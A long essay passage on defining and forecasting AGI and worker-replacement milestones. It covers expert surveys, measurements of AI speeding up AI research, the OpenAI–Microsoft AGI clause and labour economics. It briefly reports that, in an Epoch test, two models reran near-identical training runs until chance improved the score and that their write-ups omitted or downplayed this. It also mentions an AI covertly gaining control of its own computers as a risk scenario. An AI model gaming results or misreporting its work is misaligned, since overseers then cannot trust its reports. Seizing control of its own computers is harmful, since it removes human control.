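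Even so, the experts expected economic growth of only about 4 per cent a year in this scenario. Without assuming any scenario, the median forecast in every group was 2.5 per cent. If the faster rate lasted for 20 years, the economy would end up about a third larger than at the slower rate. That is a big difference, but growth of 4 per cent is still far below the yearly doubling in Cunningham's example. The experts also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050. They attributed about half of the fall, or roughly ten million jobs, to AI.

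These respondents therefore mostly reject the claim that passing a worker-replacement test would transform the economy, at least by 2050. They were far from confident, since their forecasts varied much more for the rapid scenario than overall. They may also have found it hard to accept the scenario as stated. Economists who explained why they expected near-normal growth overall cited historical averages, which are a poor guide to a scenario without precedent, along with slow adoption and shortages of infrastructure.

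Karger and colleagues then measured the sources of the experts' disagreement about the long run. Suppose one economist sees a 20 per cent chance of rapid progress and expects growth of 4 per cent if it happens and 2 per cent otherwise, for an average of 2.4 per cent. A second economist disagrees with the first only about AI. She puts the chance of rapid progress at 50 per cent, so her average is 3 per cent. A third disagrees with the first only about economics. He expects rapid progress to bring 12 per cent growth, so his average is 4 per cent.

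Disagreement about economics affected growth forecasts more than disagreement about when AI would reach a given threshold, so agreeing on a threshold and a date would leave most of the argument about growth unresolved. Differences between groups such as AI staff and economists were also small compared with the differences within each group.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate how fast AI would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He found that things these leaders predicted within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

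Todd included his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Most of the LEAP panel predicted a lower score. AI reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

AI researchers forecast progress in mathematics much less accurately. In a December 2024 survey, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. This is a good reason to distrust the HLMI and full-automation dates too, since they come from an earlier survey of the same kind of people.

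Other forecasters were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, against an actual score of 40.7 per cent. The median forecasts for three other benchmarks were also fairly close. The one clear miss was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. The survey respondents and the LEAP panel were predicting scores on the same benchmark, so differences in definition do not explain why their forecasts were so far apart.

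Forecasts about the economy have been more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. AI companies' revenue grew faster than expected, though. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach an annual rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July. So recent experience is a reason to move forecasts of feasible automation earlier, but a much weaker reason to move forecasts of job losses.

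### Disagreements about definitions and about the world

If the threshold were the main reason that forecasts differ, harder thresholds would have later dates. The table shows that they often don't.

| Forecast | What AI must be able to do | Physical work | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | Included | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | Included | 2116 |
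| LEAP experts, 2026 | 90% of non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, at up to five times the cost | Excluded | About 2057 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | Meet four conditions | Some robotics | 2033 |
| Alexander, 2026 | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Excluded | 2034 |

LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and allows a much higher cost than HLMI does. Its experts also answered after another two and a half years of rapid progress. Yet the date they forecast is about ten years later than the one for HLMI.

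One way to separate the two kinds of disagreement is to ask what date a forecaster would give for someone else's definition. Alexander's date for AGI is about 23 years earlier than the date the median LEAP expert's answers imply. LEAP's threshold is harder than his, because AI has to beat very good professionals in every desk occupation instead of being able to do 90 per cent of the jobs. But it is probably easier than his superhuman threshold, which requires AI to surpass geniuses. His figures put superhuman AI between 2038, if the medians can be added together, and the early 2040s, if the gap between AGI and superhuman AI doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

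If Alexander adopted LEAP's definition, his date would probably move by less than ten years. Waiting for a majority of the panel to agree might add a few more. The remaining ten years or so reflect a disagreement about the world, possibly about the factors Alexander discusses in his essay. He thinks AGI could come early if AI speeds up AI research, or late if computing power runs short or if AI needs to learn continuously and written notes are not a good enough substitute.

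It can be hard to tell whether forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive or about how quickly it will be adopted. Alexander wrote that the late dates from researchers at Epoch AI seemed to depend mostly on diffusion being very hard. If so, they could have accepted his date for AGI and disagreed only about adoption. Somebody from Epoch AI told him this was wrong, and he added a correction saying he would look into it further.

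Alexander's choice between Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project, is more clearly a judgment about how AI will develop. He sides with Lifland's later dates, partly because Kokotajlo's earlier ones depend on a long argument that a shortage of computing power won't slow the discovery of better algorithms. Alexander could not fully follow that argument. He expects such a shortage around 2028, so the speed of algorithmic progress after that should help show which forecaster is right.

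## Does worker replacement come too late to be the milestone to watch?

AI passes the stricter worker-replacement tests only when it can do nearly all paid work. People preparing for the dangers of advanced AI, or for very rapid change, may have to act sooner, because the decisive events could happen while most workers still have their jobs.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who has written about how to forecast AI, makes this objection to HLMI, the survey milestone at which machines do every task better and more cheaply than people. He expects HLMI to come after the developments that deserve attention, since a single difficult task is enough to delay it. He also considers AGI a poor forecasting target, partly because the term is vague and partly because he cares about how capable an AI is, not how general. An AI that could shut down power grids but couldn't run a dental reception desk would be a more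 urgent problem than one with the opposite abilities.

### Mass unemployment or superintelligence first?

Byrnes, who argued that AGI fits neither of the usual economic categories, doubts that mass unemployment will come before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In an early 2026 interview, he said he expected either catastrophe or utopia before widespread job loss.

Byrnes thinks language models get most of their abilities by imitating what people have written, and that after training they can hold new ideas only in their context. People keep building new concepts on top of other new concepts, over months in a job and over centuries in science. Even someone who packs groceries gradually learns from practice what goes where. An AI that could do every job would have to learn like this, so Byrnes expects it to work differently from today's models. Developers could then run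 it a hundred times faster than a person thinks and link a million copies. He would already call that superintelligence, so employers would have little time to replace workers before it arrived.

The interviewer expected the opposite order, with agents like today's causing a wave of unemployment a couple of years before superintelligence. Byrnes was not very confident that this was wrong. He declined to name an unemployment rate that would show superintelligence was near, since AI might take over the jobs that depend less on building new ideas.

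The disagreement is mostly about whether engineers can automate most jobs with systems that don't learn as people do. If they can, as in Marcus's thought experiment, mass unemployment could come first. But slow adoption could produce the order Byrnes describes even if he is wrong about learning. Alexander, for example, thinks superhuman AI will probably arrive before AGI has finished spreading.

### Other milestones

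AI companies and forecasts such as *AI 2027* focus particularly on the full automation of AI research. AI reaches this milestone when it can improve AI without human help, at least as fast as human researchers would.

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed a broader milestone called PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". It covers the human work needed to speed up science and technology, including chemistry and engineering as well as AI. But AI could reach this milestone without being able to do a receptionist's job.

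People who work on reducing AI risk sometimes plan around a point of no return, the day when they lose the ability to significantly reduce that risk. That day could come long before any disaster, for example if an AI system gained control of its own computers without anybody noticing. Stein-Perlman objects that people may lose this ability gradually, so there may be no such day. He adds that forecasting a point of no return means forecasting narrower events first.

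Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A collection of narrow tools could qualify. Stein-Perlman shows that the arrival of transformative AI is hard to date. Suppose the AI of 2025 would have transformed the world in ten years if progress had then stopped, and the AI of 2026 would do it in one. The later systems bring about the transition, but the earlier ones were capable of it too, so either year could count as the arrival date.

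### Why AI research is a special case

Few people do AI research. If 10,000 people did all the important work at the leading companies, they would make up about one in 17,000 American workers, and replacing them would hardly affect employment figures. But their work largely determines how soon AI can do everyone else's. If research went twice as fast, an AI that would have taken eight years to develop would take four.

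But research has its own bottlenecks. Making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70 per cent, according to *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an essay written in about October 2025 from the AI safety group Redwood Research. The group's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that the pace of progress would double if all staff, not just engineers, worked five times faster.

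An invented project shows how both estimates could be right. It takes 24 weeks: people spend 11 on engineering, 4 on choosing experiments and interpreting the results, and 9 waiting while chips run the experiments. If only the engineering is done ten times as fast, the project takes 14.1 weeks, a speedup of 1.7 times. If people do all their work five times as fast, it takes 12 weeks, a speedup of 2 times. Even if they did their work instantly, the experiments would still take 9 weeks.

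Anthropic is more pessimistic about such speed-ups. It estimated that doubling progress this way would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed, which Redwood puts at roughly a fortyfold gain. For that to hold in the example, waiting would have to take up nearly half of the project, and then the pace could not much more than double, however fast people worked. Redwood is very sceptical of Anthropic's estimate. The example also assumes that the experiments always take nine weeks, but researchers who choose better experiments need fewer of them.

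### Evidence from 2026

Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic estimates Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings used in the estimate. The estimate comes from an index that builds on Epoch AI's list of more than sixty research tasks, each scored from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it.

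If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would run about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people have to check what it does.

METR tried to measure directly how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main finding was that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

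Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, which would be about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the main estimate. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

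Even so, this is the best evidence that worker replacement is a late milestone. AI was probably already speeding up AI research at a leading company while the best agents still failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests a model's research judgement separately from its programming skill. The model decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, and a fixed coding agent carries them out on a single chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each of the eight tasks, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. A model that needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40 hours gets a multiplier of 2.

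Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The leading models' multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. In the 24-week project, a multiplier of 2.3 would cut the nine weeks of experiments to about four. If people's own work also went five times faster, the whole project would take seven weeks.

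The models' final results improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration. So newer models mainly reach a good result sooner. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' submissions and found no components that were new to the literature, though they found none in the human experts' submissions either. The tasks came with quick, reliable scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, although with so few tasks this could be chance.

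Epoch AI's test required more originality. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training. The full report, Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), puts Fable 5 at 2 per cent, effectively no improvement.

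Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Sol's write-up left this out, and Fable 5's mentioned it only in passing. Two newer models had probably been trained on the human researchers' paper but still didn't fully solve the task, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies. In each, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' human authors rejected both results.

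These findings are compatible with Opus 5.5's success on TasteVal, where the model starts with a well-defined problem and a competent programmer. Besides inventing a method, a researcher has to choose a problem and report the result honestly, and TasteVal doesn't test either of those. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the two models that started Epoch AI's test without knowing the answer. Together, the results suggest that AI can speed up research a good deal before it can replace a researcher.

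### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can't easily tell how much AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show this and that the direct evidence has to come from inside the companies. Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

The amount of code produced is hard to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July note, METR (2026) calculated that this would more than double a researcher's output, provided each line was worth as much as before. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a Cobb-Douglas formula gives an increase by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. But AI may write longer code, or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

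Asking employees doesn't solve the problem. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

Access to a company helps, but the company can still decide what the public learns. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, while the private one gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low,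 but also called a higher figure plausible.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review in November, nearly four months later.

### The case for watching the wider economy

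The order of events also affects what people should prepare for. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) contrasts several possible sequences. In one, a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough rapidly leads to superintelligence. Governments and companies would have changed little by then, so preparing to automate safety research would be especially important.

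In a "turbocharged economy", AI agents first take on more and more work across many industries, and large numbers of people lose their jobs. The intelligence explosion comes later, when different groups may be in power and AI is a much bigger political issue. Preparing for this scenario would include laws for human-level agents and ways to keep power from becoming too concentrated.

Anyone who watches only AI research is assuming that something close to the first sequence will happen. Forethought doesn't think the case for this assumption is very strong, because today's systems already seem close to causing important changes and technology rarely advances in large jumps. METR's findings make the silent version more plausible than it was in 2025, but they don't rule out both kinds of change happening together.

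Job losses also matter in themselves. For a finance ministry that depends on income tax, they are the event to prepare for, whatever the state of AI research. They could also come suddenly, as in Imas, Koh and Legg's example.

The table compares the milestones for someone who wants to act before the largest changes. The entries are rough judgements because warning time depends on the order of events.

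| Milestone | Warning time | How easy it is to observe | Link to consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research automated | Probably the longest, but perhaps only months | Hard; most evidence is inside companies | Strong if experiments and chips don't hold progress back |
| PASTA | Some, since new technology takes time to build | Discoveries are visible, but AI's share of the work often isn't | Strong for both growth and danger |
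| Point of no return | None once it has passed | Very hard, perhaps even afterwards | Direct for AI risk, by definition |
| Transformative AI | Little for anyone who waits for the effects | Easy, but late | Direct, by definition |
| Worker replacement feasible | Years if adoption is slow, little if superintelligence follows quickly | Long trials could measure it | Strong for wages, weaker for AI risk |
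| Worker replacement adopted | Probably the shortest | Easiest, through employment figures | Direct for jobs and tax revenue |

### Making a milestone checkable

Forecasters can make an early milestone more useful by saying in advance what would count as reaching it. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It described this as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Nobody can easily check such a description, so Redwood Research inferred three abilities from it:

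- AI could do virtually all AI research and development without human help, at least as fast as people would.
- In most relevant scientific fields, AI could do virtually all the remote research work of any one company or laboratory.
- AI could do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs, with enough computing power to do perhaps a quarter of that work in the United States at once.

The last of these is itself a worker-replacement test. Redwood would count the prediction as clearly false if AI obviously had none of the three abilities by the start of July 2027. It expected AI research to be the easiest to judge, at least for people inside the companies, because the companies would automate their own research as soon as they could. Anthropic had given no clear probability, so Redwood assumed it meant about 50 per cent. Redwood's own estimate was 6 per cent.

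Waiting until July 2027 would leave no time to prepare if the prediction were right. Redwood therefore worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to earlier checkpoints by compressing the *AI 2027* scenario to about 60 per cent of its length. The checkpoints are Redwood's reconstruction, not Anthropic's.

| Checkpoint | Speed of research engineers using AI | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes |
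|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times normal | About 1.5 hours long |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all the engineering | Virtually all |

Redwood itself expected December 2026 to look like the March row. The speed column is hard to check because outsiders can't measure how much faster a company's engineers work. Redwood later questioned Anthropic's claim of a fourfold productivity gain.

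The task column is easier. In November, METR's tests put GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. Redwood's rule of thumb was to halve METR's figures for tasks inside a company, which gives about two and a half working days. That is longer than Redwood expected by now but far short of the September checkpoint. The conversion is rough because METR has changed its set of tasks since Redwood chose the rule, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to put Astra on the faster schedule. Epoch AI's October test also suggests that AI was still far from automating research.

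Redwood had written that such an in-between result would lead it to expect powerful AI sooner than before, and that it thought Anthropic should then expect powerful AI later.

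## What happens when the threshold becomes a contract term or a research goal?

Redwood's checkpoints aren't binding, so forecasters can replace any that prove badly chosen. But a company that writes "AGI" into a contract can't change the term without the other party's consent, and a laboratory that adopts AGI as its goal may spend years building whatever the definition describes.

Different uses of the threshold need different kinds of definition. Forecasters need an event whose date they can estimate from measurable trends. Someone using the threshold to trigger safety measures should accept some false alarms to get early warning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* contrasts both with adjudication, which needs a yes-or-no verdict that independent evaluators can agree on. Contracts are a clear case of adjudication, because one side usually loses money from the verdict.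 A research goal should describe something worth building, but it doesn't need a precise endpoint.

### The AGI clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its preferred partner for commercialising any technology short of AGI, Fortune (2019) reported. Greg Brockman explained that licensing some of the earlier technology would pay for building AGI. OpenAI made it a condition that the deal exclude AGI, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. OpenAI said, as quoted by VentureBeat, that AGI would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft" and that the six directors of its nonprofit board would determine when the company had attained it.

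The 36-page contract became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes its definition, which is the same as the Charter's except that it uses "a highly autonomous system" instead of "systems". In a dispute, Microsoft's lawyers could have argued that the singular ruled out a collection of specialised programs like the one Marcus imagined. The definition otherwise has the same gaps as the Charter's, such as not specifying how to measure "most" work.

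Those gaps mattered because the two companies had opposite interests. OpenAI could end or renegotiate Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI, and until October 2025 it could make that decision alone. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial condition. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information that AGI would require systems able to generate the maximum profits to which OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the requirement to outperform people. At the time, OpenAI didn't expect to make an annual profit until 2029.

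Profits are easier to check than whether AI outperforms people at most work. But the reported condition concerned the ability to generate profits, so the companies could still have argued about a forecast. Profit is also a poor measure of what AI can do. If several companies sold equally good AI workers, competition could push the price down to roughly the cost of running them, and an AI that could do every job might earn its developer very little. A company with a popular but narrow product could make $100 billion without coming near AGI. The condition makes more sense as protection for investors, who would get their agreed return before losing access to the technology.

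On 28 October, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. The announcement did not name the panel's members or describe how they would decide. The Decoder objected that the companies with the most at stake would still make the decision. In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

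Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced terms that no longer depended on AGI.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI declares it and the panel verifies it | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
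| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

OpenAI now makes the payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison inferred from this phrase that the clause no longer applied. Brockman confirmed this in September, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) recounts that when Brockman was asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

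If OpenAI had formally declared AGI in March, the panel would have had to rule on the claim, and the revenue share and Microsoft's access to research would have depended on its decision. A panel that applied the 2019 definition to Astra should have rejected the claim, because Astra matched professionals on only 20.8 per cent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. By September, welcoming people to "the AGI era" had no such consequences. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

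The companies solved their problem by replacing the threshold with dates and a cap on payments, which neither side can easily dispute. But the original clause was supposed to keep the most powerful technology from a commercial partner whenever it arrived, and a licence that runs through 2032 can't do that.

### Who sets, certifies and revises the definition?

A framework called DAF-AGI, which *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* introduced in June 2026, is meant for disputes like this one. It sorts definitions of AGI into families by what they count as an achievement, then rates one example from each family as low, partial or high on five criteria. The economic family covers the worker-replacement tests, with OpenAI's Charter as its example. The Charter's definition rates "partial" on all five:

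- **A test that evaluators could agree on.** Somebody could measure the share of work that AI does better, but this would be an enormous job, and it is hard to settle whether automation is feasible without trying it.
- **Breadth.** "Most economically valuable work" covers many fields, but whoever applies the definition chooses which occupations to include.
- **Autonomy.** Replacing a worker implies some independence, but the framework treats the exact requirement as unstated.
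- **A standard of comparison.** The definition names human workers without settling the quality, supervision, cost or time allowed.
- **Stability.** No rule governs how to update the list of occupations as work changes.

Hendrycks's comparison with a well-educated adult and Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency both rate "high" on three criteria and "partial" on two. No family rates "high" on every criterion.

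The framework also covers who wrote the definition and who may revise it, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, and whether outsiders can verify or appeal it. It doesn't score these answers, because a precise definition can still leave all the power with one company. OpenAI wrote the Charter and controls any revision, and it has disclosed no procedure for making one. The October 2025 panel would have improved certification but left the definition as vague as before.

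J. E. Aguilera Briones, a business researcher, selected and grouped the definitions, did all the scoring, and says that independent raters still need to test the framework. For example, Aguilera Briones rated the Charter "partial" on autonomy. Another rater might reasonably have scored it higher because it requires "highly autonomous" systems, or kept "partial" because "highly" has no agreed meaning.

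The ratings also apply only to the Charter's wording, not to every worker-replacement test. The LEAP panel's definition fills several of the gaps, so an economic definition can be much more precise than the Charter's. But even a precise economic definition is open to the paper's deeper criticism that economic value is not a property of a mind. An employer may, for example, replace a worker with a less capable system because it is cheap.

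### Definitions that serve their authors

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue more broadly in *The AI Con* (2025) that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term and that definitions of AGI serve the interests of the people who write them. A company that promises to replace most workers can attract investors who hope for a share of the wages saved. Employers can use the same promise to cut staff or worsen conditions, even if the technology can't do the work properly.

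Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model than Astra, has matched professionals on 41.3 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so Bender and Hanna's low opinion of what language models can do now looks dated. Their point about interests doesn't depend on that opinion, and the AGI clause supports their point. OpenAI wrote a definition, reserved the right to decide when it had met that definition, and stood to gain commercially from the decision. DAF-AGI adds that a company can use a vague definition to suggest that AGI is close when it wants capital and distant when it wants to avoid regulation.

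But an interested party can propose a useful threshold if outsiders can check the result. OpenAI designed GDPval, its test of office work, yet a rival's model, Claude Opus 4.1, got the best score in OpenAI's 2025 paper. This suggests that OpenAI didn't choose the tasks to favor its own products. Anyone who distrusts the result can object to particular tasks, question the graders or repeat the comparison. Outsiders could do little of this with a private vote by OpenAI's directors.

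Checking a test's results doesn't remove its designer's influence over what it measures, though. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge or on dealing with colleagues, so even honestly reported scores can make AI look closer to replacing people than it is. Outsiders need to be able to challenge the choice of tasks as well as the marking. Even then, they may be checking progress towards a goal they would not have chosen.

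### The Turing Trap

Researchers tend to build what their tests reward. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that the field has concentrated too much on human-like AI since Turing proposed his imitation game. An AI that closely imitates a worker is useful mainly as a substitute for her, while AI that does things people can't is more likely to augment them, extending what they can achieve.

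The difference affects workers' bargaining power. Suppose the dental practice earns $70,000 a year more with its receptionist than it would with nobody at the desk. If an AI that can do her whole job costs $30,000, the most the practice has reason to pay her falls from $70,000 to $30,000. If the AI is instead a $10,000 tool that is useless without her but raises her contribution to $100,000, that maximum rises to $90,000.

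Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because workers who lose economic power also lose political power. People whose work nobody needs depend on whoever controls the machines, and they have little power to change that. He thinks technologists, managers and governments all have excessive incentives to automate. Taxes are one such incentive. If two companies each use AI to make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none, both pay corporate tax, but only the first also generates payroll taxes and income tax on wages.

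He also thinks automation alone would produce less value. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and pottery, but no modern medicine. Most of the improvement in living standards since then came from new goods and services. This is a good argument against treating the automation of a fixed list of jobs as the final goal. It is weaker when the goal is AI that can replace scientists and inventors, because such an AI could develop the medicine too.

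The line between replacing and augmenting people is also less clear than the receptionist example suggests. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied to Brynjolfsson that automating one person's skill can augment many others. London taxi drivers spent years memorising the city's streets. Navigation software automated that skill, which hurt the drivers who had it but allowed many other people to drive for a living. If the receptionist's tool let anyone with a day's training do her job, the practice would have many more applicants and could pay her far less than $90,000.

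### Pro-worker AI

Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson take account of this problem in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable, which is a stricter condition than being helpful at work. They distinguish technologies that speed up workers, improve existing machines, automate tasks, spread expertise to less skilled people, or create new tasks for people. They consider only the last of these clearly pro-worker. Employers may need fewer workers if each one works faster, and spreading expertise can lower the pay of those who already had it.

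They think the market on its own will produce too little pro-worker AI, partly because the pursuit of AGI directs developers towards automation. Worker-replacement benchmarks could strengthen this bias. Suppose a company builds a tool that lets ordinary electricians diagnose faults that used to need a specialist engineer. The tool would score zero on the Remote Labor Index, which requires the AI to do the whole project without a person. To measure the tool's value, a tester would have to compare electricians with and without it, as the MIT experiment did with radiologists.

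Such comparisons would give developers another target, but it's less clear how far anyone can steer the technology. A model that writes good code can help a programmer take on harder projects or let her employer manage without her. Which of these happens may depend more on product design, taxes and how firms organise work than on which abilities developers choose to build. Governments have the most direct influence where they pay for much of the work, as in health care and education, and Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson recommend that they use it there.

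### When does better AI raise labour income?

In *The Turing Valley*, Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, economists at IESE Business School, model an economy in which production requires several kinds of knowledge and firms combine people and machines to use that knowledge efficiently. In the model, total labour income falls when AI improves at something it does worse than people, and rises when AI improves at something it already does better.

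A simplified example with the parcel insurer shows why. To handle a claim, someone must find the right rule and judge whether the customer's story is true. The insurer gains $100 if both are done correctly and nothing otherwise. A clerk finds the right rule 40 per cent of the time and judges the story correctly 90 per cent of the time, so alone she produces 0.4 × 0.9 × $100 = $36 per claim. The AI finds the right rule 80 per cent of the time but judges the story correctly only 30 per cent of the time, so alone it produces $24. If the AI finds the rule and the clerk judges the story, they produce $72. AIs are plentiful and can always work alone, so renting one costs $24 per claim, and competition between insurers leaves the other $48 to the clerk.

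| AI's ability | AI alone | Clerk and AI together | Left for the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules 80%, stories 30% | $24 | $72 | $48 |
| Rules improve to 90% | $27 | $81 | $54 |
| Stories improve to 40% instead | $32 | $72 | $40 |

When the AI gets better at finding rules, the team's output rises by more than the AI's rent, so the clerk earns more. When it gets better at judging stories, the team produces no more than before because she still judges them herself. But the AI is now worth more on its own, so its rent goes up and her income falls.

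The example is too simple to show what happens once AI is better at both steps. In the full model, firms can arrange people and machines in hierarchies, in which one passes the problems it can't solve to another. Further improvements can then raise total labour income again, because AI becomes a better partner for people. If AI starts out worse than people at everything and improves gradually, total labour income falls before it rises, which explains the "valley" in the title. Some workers could still lose out while the total recovers.

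In this model, labour income is highest when AI is as good as possible at the kinds of knowledge where people are relatively weak and as bad as possible where they are relatively strong, unless people are weak in every kind. Many AGI tests reward almost the opposite. Under the geometric mean of Hendrycks's ten abilities, for example, a developer raises the score most by improving the AI's weakest ability, and long-term memory was the clearest weakness of the models tested. Improving it could make AI far more useful, but could also reduce what employers have to pay people who remember how their workplace runs.

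The improvement can be worthwhile even if it lowers labour income. An AI that judges stories correctly 40 per cent of the time gets eight more claims in a hundred right when it works alone. The gain goes to the AI's owners, or to customers if competition lowers prices, so whether the clerk ends up better off depends on whether she owns a share of the AI or buys enough of what it makes cheaper.
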